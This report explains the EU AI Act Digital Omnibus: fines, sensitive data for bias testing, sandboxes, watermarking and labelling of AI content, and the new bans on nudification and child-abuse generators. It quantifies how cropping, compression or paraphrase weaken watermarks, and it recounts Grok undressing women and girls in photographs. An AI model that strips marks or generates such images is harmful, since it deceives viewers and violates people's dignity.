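| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | €1 million |

The old maximum for breaching the high-risk rules was 15% of this company's turnover. An authority would probably never have imposed a fine that large, because fines must be proportionate, so the new cap mainly gives the company and its investors more certainty.

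The Omnibus keeps the sudden jump in maximum fines but, for high-risk breaches, moves it to larger companies. The cap for these breaches is now €4.5 million for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million, but €15 million for a company just above the size limits. For prohibited practices, the jump still comes when a company stops being an SME. If a company with a turnover of €50 million outgrows the SME limit on employees, its cap rises from €3.5 million to €35 million. Keeping the higher cap for prohibited practices makes sense, because a company can avoid social scoring without a large legal department.

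None of this changes the requirements for high-risk systems themselves. A CV screener from a small firm can reject as many applicants as one from a large firm, and it must meet the same requirements on accuracy, bias and human oversight. The Omnibus also keeps the rule that smaller providers must be as rigorous as compliance requires. Simplified documents could still leave out something an inspector needs, depending on the Commission's form and guidelines.

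### Why testing for bias can require sensitive data

Suppose the CV screener shortlists 60 of 1,000 applicants from an ethnic minority and 100 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from the majority. The company can see this gap only if it knows which applicants belong to the minority.

Even if the company removes ethnicity from the CVs, the software may still favour names, postcodes or schools that are more common in one group, and the company then has no direct way to check the results for ethnic bias.

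The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. One exception is for laws that serve a substantial public interest, and the AI Act relies on it to let companies use such data to find and correct bias. Companies don't need this exception to compare men with women or older applicants with younger ones, because sex and age are not special categories.

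The Omnibus moves the permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extends it to many more organisations.

| Who wants to use the data | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | No permission in the Act | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary to address bias likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination |

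The recitals give the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences. It may not be high-risk, but if it is biased, some groups could lose access to a public service.

Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions, which the Official Journal of the European Union sets out in full:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
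- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
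- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* describes the return of strict necessity as one of the deal's stricter safeguards. The change probably matters less than that suggests, because the Commission's draft had kept all six conditions, and the one about other data already rules out using sensitive data merely for convenience. The word "strictly" should still help an authority or court in a doubtful case.

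Because the permission moved from Article 10 to Article 4a, which already applies, providers can rely on it while preparing their systems. Article 10 is among the high-risk rules that now start in December 2027 or August 2028, so the delay would have postponed the permission too if it had stayed there.

### Problems with using Article 4a

The fourth condition may be awkward for the retailer that ranks CVs. The retailer has the applicants' data, but the vendor understands the model and is the one that can fix it. The retailer cannot simply send the vendor a file of applicants' ethnic origins. It could run the test itself and share only totals for each group. It is less clear whether the retailer could hire a specialist to run the test, because Article 4a does not specify whether a contractor acting for the retailer counts as another party.

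Deleting the data protects applicants if someone later breaks into the retailer's systems, but bias can return when the vendor retrains the model, and the retailer would then need new data to find it.

The retailer also has to get the data, and Article 4a does not oblige applicants to reveal their ethnicity or health. Those who answer may differ from those who don't. In a small company, there may be too few people in each group to tell bias from chance.

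The extended permission also doesn't require anyone to look for bias. A company whose system isn't high-risk may prefer not to test, since a bad result could become evidence in a discrimination case. Article 4a usefully removes a legal obstacle for companies that want to test, but it does little to get reluctant companies to do so.

### How far the law followed the joint opinion

Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the data-protection authorities supported extending the permission but wanted tight limits on it. They asked for a test of strict necessity and a requirement that the bias pose a "sufficiently serious" risk of harm, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Parliament and the Council adopted the strict necessity test. They also listed the kinds of harm that count, but did not say how serious the harm must be.

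The opinion was not binding, but it covered most of the proposal, and Parliament and the Council followed a good deal of it.

| Recommendation by the EDPB and EDPS | Followed? |
|---|---|
| Limit the use of sensitive data to serious cases | Mostly |
| Keep companies' AI literacy duty | Yes, but in a weaker form |
| Keep registration of Annex III systems that providers consider exempt | Yes, with less information |
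| Involve data-protection authorities directly in sandboxes | Yes |
| Give the EDPB an advisory role on EU-level sandboxes and observer status on the European AI Board | No |
| State in the articles that the AI Office does not supervise the EU institutions' own AI | Only in a recital |
| Consider keeping the original date for some high-risk duties, such as transparency | No |

The last refusal probably matters most to the public, because some transparency duties, such as telling job applicants about hiring software, did not depend on finished standards.

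### Sandboxes and real-world testing

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests an AI system under a plan agreed with the supervising authority. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the AI Act for breaches during the test, but it remains liable for any harm it causes.

Member states now have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to get at least one sandbox running, alone or with other countries. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems start only four months later, so a company in a country that uses all the extra time may get little help preparing for them.

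The AI Office may now also set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority access for SMEs and small mid-caps. This priority may help fewer firms than it appears to, because the sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built by the same company or group as the underlying general-purpose model, or built into very large online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds a CV screener on another company's language model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

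Companies can now test AI for any Section A product, as well as Annex III systems, in real conditions outside a sandbox. For Section B products, such as cars and now machinery, each member state decides whether to allow testing under the new Article 60a. If it does, it must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require a testing plan agreed with the relevant authority.

These frameworks must include most of the Act's usual safeguards, such as informed consent from participants. They can omit the rule that testers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That rule would be hard to apply to a car that has already braked, but omitting it makes the other precautions more important.

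### A duty that became stricter

Some changes did not make the rules easier for companies. A hospital that uses a general office chatbot to rank job applicants becomes a provider under Article 25, and it then needs information that only the chatbot's original provider has.

The 2024 Act already required the original provider to cooperate and give reasonable technical access. The Commission did not propose changing this, but Parliament wanted the duty made more specific. The final text therefore lists the documents, information and testing access that the original provider must give where relevant. Refusing to help can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with lower caps for smaller firms.

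Parliament also wanted to put this duty on companies whose general-purpose models are built into high-risk systems. The negotiators chose a milder rule, under which the model's supplier and the high-risk system's provider must agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

The hospital cannot rely on any of this before December 2027, when Article 25 starts to apply to Annex III systems. Even then, the original provider owes no help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and the threat of a fine gives more providers a reason to rule them out. The hospital should therefore check a general chatbot's terms of use before adapting it to rank applicants. If the terms exclude high-risk uses, the hospital could take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the documents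 it needs to meet them.

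## Marking and labelling AI-generated content

Most chatbots and image generators are not high-risk systems, but their providers must still meet the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, except that the Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a machine-readable way.

### Four duties in one article

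The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide Article 50 into four duties, two for providers and two for deployers.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people they face an AI | Provider | Designing the system so that users know, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking | Provider | Putting a machine-readable signal in synthetic images, video, audio and text, and offering a way to detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems |
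| Giving notice of biometric analysis | Deployer | Telling people that a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling | Deployer | Disclosing visibly or audibly that a deepfake, or certain text on matters of public interest, comes from AI | 2 August 2026 |

Suppose a company launched a video generator with a built-in chat assistant in 2025, and an advertising agency uses it to show a famous footballer praising a shoe. From 2 August 2026, the company had to make sure users knew the assistant was a machine, and the agency had to label the advert. The company had until 2 December to start marking its videos. That marking doesn't replace the agency's label, because viewers can't see it.

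The shoe brand has no labelling duty if it only commissioned the advert and left the use of AI to the agency. A fan who makes a similar clip for fun has no such duty either, because the Act does not treat personal use as deployment. A social network that only hosts the clip also has no labelling duty, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to deal with risks from deceptive content. The fan's clip should still contain the provider's mark, which may be the only sign of where it came from.

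The long exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover Article 50. A recruitment chatbot that avoids the high-risk rules because it was on sale before December 2027 must still tell applicants they are talking to a machine.

### How six months became four

The December deadline was a compromise. The Commission and the Council had wanted to give existing systems six months, until February 2027, while Parliament had wanted to give them three.

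The Council announced the result as three months instead of four, probably because it combined the length in Parliament's proposal with the date in the final compromise. The mistake has no legal effect, because Article 111(4) sets the deadline as a date. The new bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on the same day.

According to Recital 38, in the Official Journal of the European Union, the extra time was meant to let providers adapt without disrupting the market. A video generator launched on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day, while one launched in July had four more months. It is less clear whether the July generator kept the extra time if its provider replaced the underlying model in October. The recital that protects further copies of the same "type and model" covers only high-risk systems, so marking the new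 version's output immediately was the safest choice.

According to the European Commission, nobody has to go back and mark or label images, audio or video generated before 2 August. This doesn't apply to text on matters of public interest, so a company that generated such an article in July and published it in September without proper human review had to label it. Article 111(4) doesn't mention what older systems produced between August and December, so much of that content will probably never be marked.

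### How marking works

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes several techniques, which have different weaknesses.

*Signed metadata* is a note inside the file. When the video generator finishes a clip, it records that the clip is AI-generated, adds the time, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the note and whether the signed information has changed since. Signing takes little computation and the check gives a clear answer, but the note is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and some websites strip metadata from uploaded pictures.

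An *imperceptible watermark* is part of the content itself. In a simple version for images, the generator uses a secret key to create a pattern that makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker. The detector multiplies the image by the same pattern and adds up the results, which mostly cancel out in an unmarked image but accumulate in a marked one.

This is why a watermark can survive cropping. Suppose the generator changes each pixel by one brightness level, while the picture's natural variation is about 20 levels. Over a million pixels, the watermark adds 1,000,000 to the sum and random variation typically adds 20 × √1,000,000, or 20,000, so the signal is 50 times the noise. If someone keeps only a 100-by-100-pixel corner, the signal falls to 10,000 and the noise to 2,000, a ratio of five. Compression that removed half of the remaining signal would lower the ratio to 2.5,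 which is too low for a confident answer. Real images are less regular, and the detector also has to work out which part of the pattern the image contains, which is harder if the image has been rotated or stretched.

Audio watermarks work similarly, with small changes to the sound instead of to pixels.

*Text watermarks* alter the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the possible next tokens into two equal groups, then slightly favours one. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured group.

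In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured group by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven. A watermarked text might have 140, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone paraphrases it and removes half of the excess, 120 are left. A detector that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag about one in 350 human-written texts. In a 1,000-token text, the same paraphrase would leave about 600 favoured tokens, still more than six standard deviations above chance. Text watermarks therefore work much better on long essays than on short posts. They also work less well on factual answers, where the model may have only one sensible next word.

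*Logging and fingerprinting* leave the content unchanged. With logging, the provider keeps a record of the output. With fingerprinting, it keeps a compact description of it that should still match after small edits. Removing a mark from a file doesn't defeat either method, because the evidence is in the provider's records. But storing information about what users make creates privacy risks and can be expensive.

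### What marks have to survive

Signatories to the code must test their marks against ordinary changes such as cropping, compression, screenshots, rotation, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing followed by scanning. They must also test them against deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying one onto a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as fake.

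The European Commission sets no minimum detection rate for any of these tests. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each signatory uses its own benchmarks and industry practice. Two companies could both report good results after cropping, even if one removed a tenth of each picture and the other removed nine tenths. Under the code, a company's techniques are also assessed together, so losing the metadata in a screenshot is acceptable if the watermark survives.

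Even a very robust mark shows only whether content came from a system that uses that mark. A photograph with no mark might be genuine, or it might come from a system that doesn't mark its output, or someone might have removed the mark. Forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in unmarked content, could help, but the code's drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

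### What the code of practice asks for

The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code, and six independent experts led it. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on marking, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann chaired the group on labelling, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan. According to the Commission, participants included AI providers, developers of marking technology, civil society groups and academics. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026.

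Providers must normally use both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text doesn't need one. Providers can add logging or fingerprinting but can't rely on either alone. A closed product, such as a car's navigation system, can use a single layer of marking if its output can't easily leave the product.

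Providers must also offer a detector, normally for free. Someone who suspects that the footballer's advert is fake should be able to upload it and get an understandable answer, and the provider must then delete the upload. Providers can limit detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, because the results are less reliable. This restriction reduces the risk of false accusations, for example against students, but most people then can't check the kind of AI output they probably read most often.

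At first, each company's detector may recognise only that company's watermarks, so someone with a suspicious video may have to try several detectors. The European Commission gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could build a shared detector, agree on a common way to send queries between detectors, or add a public "signpost" that directs software to the right company's detector.

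The rules for deployers are simpler. A visual deepfake needs an icon or label containing the letters "AI" that viewers can see without clicking anything. The label should appear at the start of a video, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio deepfake normally needs a short spoken notice at the beginning. The EU provides a free icon, but companies can design their own.

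### What a signature is worth

Signing the code is voluntary. A company can sign the section for providers, the section for deployers, or both, but the European Commission does not let it choose individual commitments within a section.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve such a code through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether following a code is adequate to comply with Article 50, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can still impose common rules through an implementing act. The Commission and the Board both found this code adequate.

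Recital 41, in the Official Journal of the European Union, states that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, which makes them weaker than harmonised standards. If the video generator's watermark keeps failing, an authority doesn't have to presume that the company complied just because it followed the code.

The code warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission (2026) is less careful on its signatories page, where it describes the code as a legally certain way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance".

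Signing still has practical benefits. Authorities will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the code's measures, and they may take its efforts into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must justify its own methods, ideally by comparing them with the code point by point, and should expect more requests for information. Large companies can manage that, but a small one may find it easier to sign.

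### Hard cases in the guidelines

The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 50 on 8 May 2026, the day after the Omnibus deal, and took comments until 3 June, as Agence Europe reported. It published the final version on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. Like the guidelines on high-risk systems, the final version is not binding.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) pointed out that the draft guidelines already treated a realistic fake as a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive. According to European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the final version kept most of the draft's approach but gave more detail on what counts as a deepfake, including depictions of plausible subjects that don't exist. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) calls the result strict.

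It also stretches the wording of the Act, which defines a deepfake as resembling "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. The Commission would include realistic depictions of people who have never existed. This makes sense as policy, since a photograph of an invented flood victim can mislead people as easily as a fake of a real one. But a company fined for not labelling an invented person could reasonably argue in court that the Act's definition doesn't cover it.

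#### Light editing

Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the content's substance alone. The European Commission gives examples on both sides.

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Rewriting a text so that its style and meaning change |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing red-eye or blurring a face | Replacing a face or changing someone's skin colour |
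| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | Changing colours so much that the picture's message changes |
| Removing noise from a recording | Imitating a particular person's voice |

The exception applies to each edit separately, so an app that corrects spelling and writes summaries has to mark only the summaries. Removing a person from a picture is harder to classify. Deleting a stranger from the background of a holiday photograph probably changes nothing important, but deleting a minister from a photograph of a meeting changes what the picture shows. Software can't always tell these cases apart, so a cautious provider may mark every removal. If providers do that with many kinds of edit, the mark will be less informative, because it will appear on tidied-up photographs as well as invented scenes.

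#### Satire

A deepfake in an obviously satirical, artistic or fictional work still needs a disclosure, but the deployer can make it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's example is an image that puts a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their decisions. The ordinary labelling rules apply if the audience might mistake the joke for news, or if the content is both creative and informative.

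Some jokes aren't deepfakes because nobody could believe they were real. For example, an AI-generated image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no deepfake label, although the image generator must still mark it.

The test depends on the audience the deployer can reasonably foresee, including children and people who know little about AI. A satirical magazine doesn't have to predict every repost by strangers. But people who see a picture outside the magazine's website may not have the context that made the joke obvious, which is a good reason to put a small label in the image itself.

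#### Text under editorial control

Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. They don't have to if someone has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

Suppose a local newspaper uses AI to summarise a town council decision. The summary needs no label if an editor with relevant knowledge checks the facts and can change or reject it, and the newspaper publicly names who is responsible. Correcting only the grammar is not enough, and neither is a review by a second AI system. If the newspaper lets AI substantially rewrite the summary after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

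Readers mainly need to know whether someone takes responsibility for a story, whatever software helped write it, and this rule is based on that need. But they can't see how carefully the editor checked the story. A publisher that approves hundreds of AI articles a day could claim the exception, and an authority would have to examine the publisher's records to find out whether anyone had really checked the articles.

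AI translations need no machine-readable mark, but some may still need a label. The European Commission lists a translated article as exempt from labelling when a person has reviewed it, which implies that a news site should label unreviewed machine translations on public matters.

### How ready providers were in December

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. By 18 November, the European Commission counted 266, of which 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. Signatories of the marking section include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The list does not include xAI, which makes Grok, or the image generator Midjourney, but the code is voluntary and they may comply by other means.

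Most of the largest providers had therefore committed to marking before the deadline, but the list doesn't show how many had working systems on 2 December. Signatories must test their marks and give authorities their compliance documents on request, but the code doesn't require them to publish their test results. Some of the 103 sell detection tools or do other work related to marking, so the number overstates how many generative systems the signatures cover.

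There were still no common standards for watermarks, and signatories had two more months to connect their detectors. Many people will first judge the marking system by whether they can check a suspicious picture without knowing which company's AI made it.

### Whether the delay was justified

The strongest reason for the delay is that the Commission's own timetable would have left existing providers less than eight weeks between the final code and the start of the duty. They would have had to add two layers of marking, build a public detector and test both in that time. Small companies that use another firm's model might also have had to wait for that firm to add a watermark. The new deadline gave existing providers almost six months from the final code.

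However, providers had known since 2024 that they would have to mark their output, and according to the code, several techniques were readily available. Almost every popular generator was on the market before August, so the exception covered most of the content people were likely to see. It also favoured established companies, since a start-up launching in September had to comply immediately while its larger competitors could wait.

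A four-month delay was a reasonable compromise for watermarks, which are difficult to build and test. The case for delaying signed metadata was weaker, because it already had established standards. Parliament and the Council could have required metadata from 2 August and watermarks from 2 December. Many files would still have lost their metadata as people shared them, but newsrooms and researchers who received the originals could have started checking them four months earlier.

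## The ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child abuse material

Two new bans in Article 5 of the AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The best-known targets are nudification apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Older generators also had to start marking their output that day, but a machine-readable mark showing that an image came from AI does little to help someone whose classmates have already seen a fake nude of her.

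### How a simplification bill gained a ban

About five weeks after the Commission proposed the Omnibus without either ban, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gained a picture-editing feature, and people began using it to undress women and girls in photographs. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes that users made and shared directly on Musk's social network, X. *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (Vaid Dhulia, 2026) puts the number of images of women and children in the millions. X blamed its users for the prompts they typed, according to *Sexualized images on X*, a commentary by the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch.

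Grok made the problem much more visible, but specialised tools were already popular. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudification sites in October 2025, two months before Grok's new feature. AlgorithmWatch cites a Der Spiegel report that people had made AI nudes of young women and girls at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities in 2024. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that up to 95% of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women.

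Only a new law can add to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5, and the Omnibus was already going through Parliament and the Council with a deadline in August. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and that the Omnibus was an opportunity to address it. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits him with leading the push for the measure. Left-wing groups in Parliament had also made a ban their priority.

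A ban on fake nudes has little to do with cutting paperwork. Recital 11, in the Official Journal of the European Union, links the two on the grounds that an explicit rule makes companies' obligations clearer. That link is weak, but both institutions wanted the ban, and a separate law would have taken longer.

### What the two bans cover

Points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1) define the two kinds of material. For child sexual abuse material, the Act relies on Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's criminal law on the subject.

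| | Intimate material (ba) | Child sexual abuse material (bb) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears | An identifiable real person | A child under 18, or someone who appears to be one |
| What it shows | Intimate parts, or sexually explicit activity | Sexually explicit conduct, or sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes, including in live performances |
| Must it be realistic? | Yes | The AI Act sets no separate condition; the directive's definition decides |
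| Effect of consent | Explicit consent makes it lawful | None |
| Main exception | Medical care for patients who cannot consent | A "without right" defence in national law |

For intimate material, the test of realism applies to the person's face, voice or body, not the setting. A lifelike nude of a television presenter standing on the moon would count, even if the body looks nothing like hers, but a nude of someone who doesn't exist would not.

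The person must have consented to that particular image. Posting a holiday photograph online isn't consent to a nude version of it.

Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexually explicit activity. AlgorithmWatch points out that Grok's users also put people in underwear and swimsuits, so some of the images that led to the ban would fall outside it. Victims might still rely on privacy law or national rules on the use of their image.

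Article 5(1b) limits what counts as manipulation when the material is already intimate. Brightening such a picture or changing its background doesn't count, but exposing more of the person's body does.

The "without right" defence allows police, for example, to handle child sexual abuse material in an investigation. Recital 13 also mentions red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Providers need this to find out whether their safeguards work. They can use pictures of consenting adults to test safeguards against intimate images, but there is no equivalent for child abuse material. The defence also has to exist in national law, so a company that tests in several countries must check the law in each.

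### Who breaks the bans

Article 5(1a) limits both bans. A provider breaks them by selling or putting into service a system in either of these situations:

- Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, getting it takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

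A system isn't illegal just because it can produce such images. But a provider with poor safeguards remains responsible even if it blames its users' prompts, as X did.

A deployer breaks the bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. If an advertising agency uses an image generator with poor safeguards for shoe adverts, the provider may be breaking the law, but the agency isn't, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. The agency would be breaking the law if it deliberately bypassed a lawful generator's safeguards to make one.

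*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) states that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That probably overstates the ban's scope, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities. If a teenager runs a classmate's photograph through an undressing app at home, the app's provider breaks the AI Act, but the teenager probably doesn't.

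Criminal law may still apply to the teenager. The EU wants member states to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes a crime by 2027, according to Digital Watch's *New Spanish bill targets AI misuse of images and voices*. The 2024 directive on violence against women sets that deadline, but it mainly covers people who make such images and then publish them. So someone who keeps the images private may escape both laws, unless national law is stricter.

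### Six systems under the test

| System | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated undressing app | Banned | Its purpose |
| General image generator with filters | Allowed if the filters are good enough | Its safeguards |
| Openly released model that others strip of its safeguards | The stripped version is banned if it is offered for undressing people; the original depends on the facts | How much modification it took |
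| Virtual try-on service | Allowed | Intimate parts stay covered |
| Simulation of a patient's surgery | Allowed | The patient's consent |
| Nude cartoon of a politician | Allowed | It isn't realistic |

Under recital 12, a system intended to make intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The provider of an undressing app therefore can't comply just by telling users in the terms of service to upload only pictures of themselves. A box ticked by the uploader isn't enough either, because it doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed. A service that verified consent would be lawful.

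Whether the ban covers a general image generator depends almost entirely on its safeguards, since after the Grok affair no provider can call this kind of misuse unforeseeable. Recital 12's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. A system isn't illegal just because one user gets past the filters, but the provider has to respond when it learns of the problem. A feature that undressed people on request, as Grok's did, would be very hard to defend under this test, at least where the results exposed intimate parts.

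A shop's try-on service can show a customer in a swimsuit without special consent. If it offered transparent underwear that exposed intimate parts, it would need the explicit consent of the person shown. The provider should also consider whether customers could easily make the service remove clothing altogether, because the rule on safeguards applies regardless of the shop's intent.

The ban allows a surgeon to show a patient a realistic simulation of her breast reconstruction if the patient explicitly agrees. If a patient is unconscious in an emergency, medical professionals can use such images for diagnosis and treatment without consent, as long as they follow medical and data protection law. The ban does not cover an anatomy program for students that depicts nobody identifiable.

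The exclusion for cartoons applies only to intimate material. Whether a drawing counts as child sexual abuse material depends on the directive's definition and on national law.

### How good the safeguards must be

The objection that "reasonable and adequate" is vague has some merit. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but it sets no success rate and specifies no particular filter. Recital 12 is less strict, accepting state-of-the-art measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.

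Suppose people try to get such images from a popular generator a million times a year, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts. The provider could argue that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood, but the generator would still have produced 1,000 images. An authority relying on the article might reach a different conclusion from one relying on the recital.

More precise rules would have drawbacks too. A fixed list of filters would soon be out of date, and a required success rate would mean little without an agreed test. The vagueness mostly affects general-purpose tools, because an authority doesn't have to assess the safeguards of an app designed to undress people in images without their consent.

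The timing is harder to defend, because the Commission published draft guidelines on the bans only on the day the bans took effect. It is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Providers of general image generators had to decide whether their safeguards were adequate before they could read even the draft. The final version is unlikely to settle every dispute, because the guidelines are not binding.

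### Openly released models

A company can watch for misuse of an image generator that runs on its own website and quickly improve the filters, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

Under Recital 12, when someone gets past the safeguards, the provider's response only has to be reasonable for that system, given how the provider released it. The provider also isn't responsible for results that require a significant technical modification. If someone strips out the safeguards and offers the result as an undressing app, that person becomes the provider of a banned system.

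But neither Article 5 nor the recitals define how much modification is "significant". If the threshold is low, developers could release models with token safeguards and blame whoever removed them. If it is high, openly releasing any capable image model could become legally risky.

The bans apply to AI systems, not to models on their own. According to a recital of the 2024 Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only the model could therefore argue that the bans don't apply until someone builds a tool with it.

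The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and small apps called Spaces. Only 3% of the audited Spaces moderated their own output, although the site's rules forbid non-consensual sexual images. Lead researcher Paul Bouchaud said that most of the Spaces tested could make such images and that people were using them to do so. The Next Web argues that bans on apps leave the underlying models available. That criticism is fair for the models, but a Space is a working app with an interface, so it appears to be an AI system and can break the EU ban even if nobody advertised it for undressing people.

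### Whether existing law was enough

Authorities already had some powers. The University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* quotes Guido Noto La Diega, a professor there, as saying that EU law allowed regulators to order X to change or switch off Grok's feature. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority banned the nudification service Clothoff from processing Italian users' data (MLex, *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data*, 2025).

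The Digital Services Act gives regulators a way to deal with X, but it is less suited to a small website that makes the images and leaves users to share them elsewhere. The Italian order protected people only in Italy, and from only one service. Under the new ban, an authority can act against an undressing app because of the app's purpose, without first tracing what happened to a particular victim's photograph.

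Weak enforcement was at least as big a problem as gaps in the law. Indicator found more than 25,000 adverts for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. According to AlgorithmWatch, Meta had taken some action, such as blocking searches for "nudify" and suing one company that advertised such tools.

Under Recital 15, prosecutors can still bring criminal charges over conduct covered by the new bans, but member states must make sure that nobody receives two criminal punishments for the same conduct.

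### Satire and free expression

In recital 14, Parliament and the Council accept that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They call the interference proportionate because the ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented.

The ban contains no exception for satire. An artist can draw a prime minister naked to mock him, but can't use AI to make a photorealistic version without his consent, even with a large label saying it is AI-generated. The labelling rules for deepfakes are more lenient and require only a discreet disclosure from satirists.

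The stricter approach is reasonable. A label may stop people from believing the picture, but it doesn't undo the humiliation, and anyone who reposts the picture can crop the label out. Satirists can still use cartoons, or realistic images that reveal less. Without this rule, makers of fake nudes of female politicians could easily claim to be joking.

### The first days of the ban

Both bans carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so an independent nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. An order to take the system off the market would probably matter more to a business that small.

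McNamara welcomed the start of the ban, saying victims had long been left to seek a remedy after the event and "now we are stopping it at source", Kitson reports. But on the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation had checked the sites for Green members of Parliament. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that appeared to have gone offline operated under Estonian law.

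Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". A check on the first day can't show how well authorities will enforce the ban, especially when some countries have been slow to set up an authority. But the sites' operators had known the date for months, and the prospect of the ban had evidently not made most of them leave.

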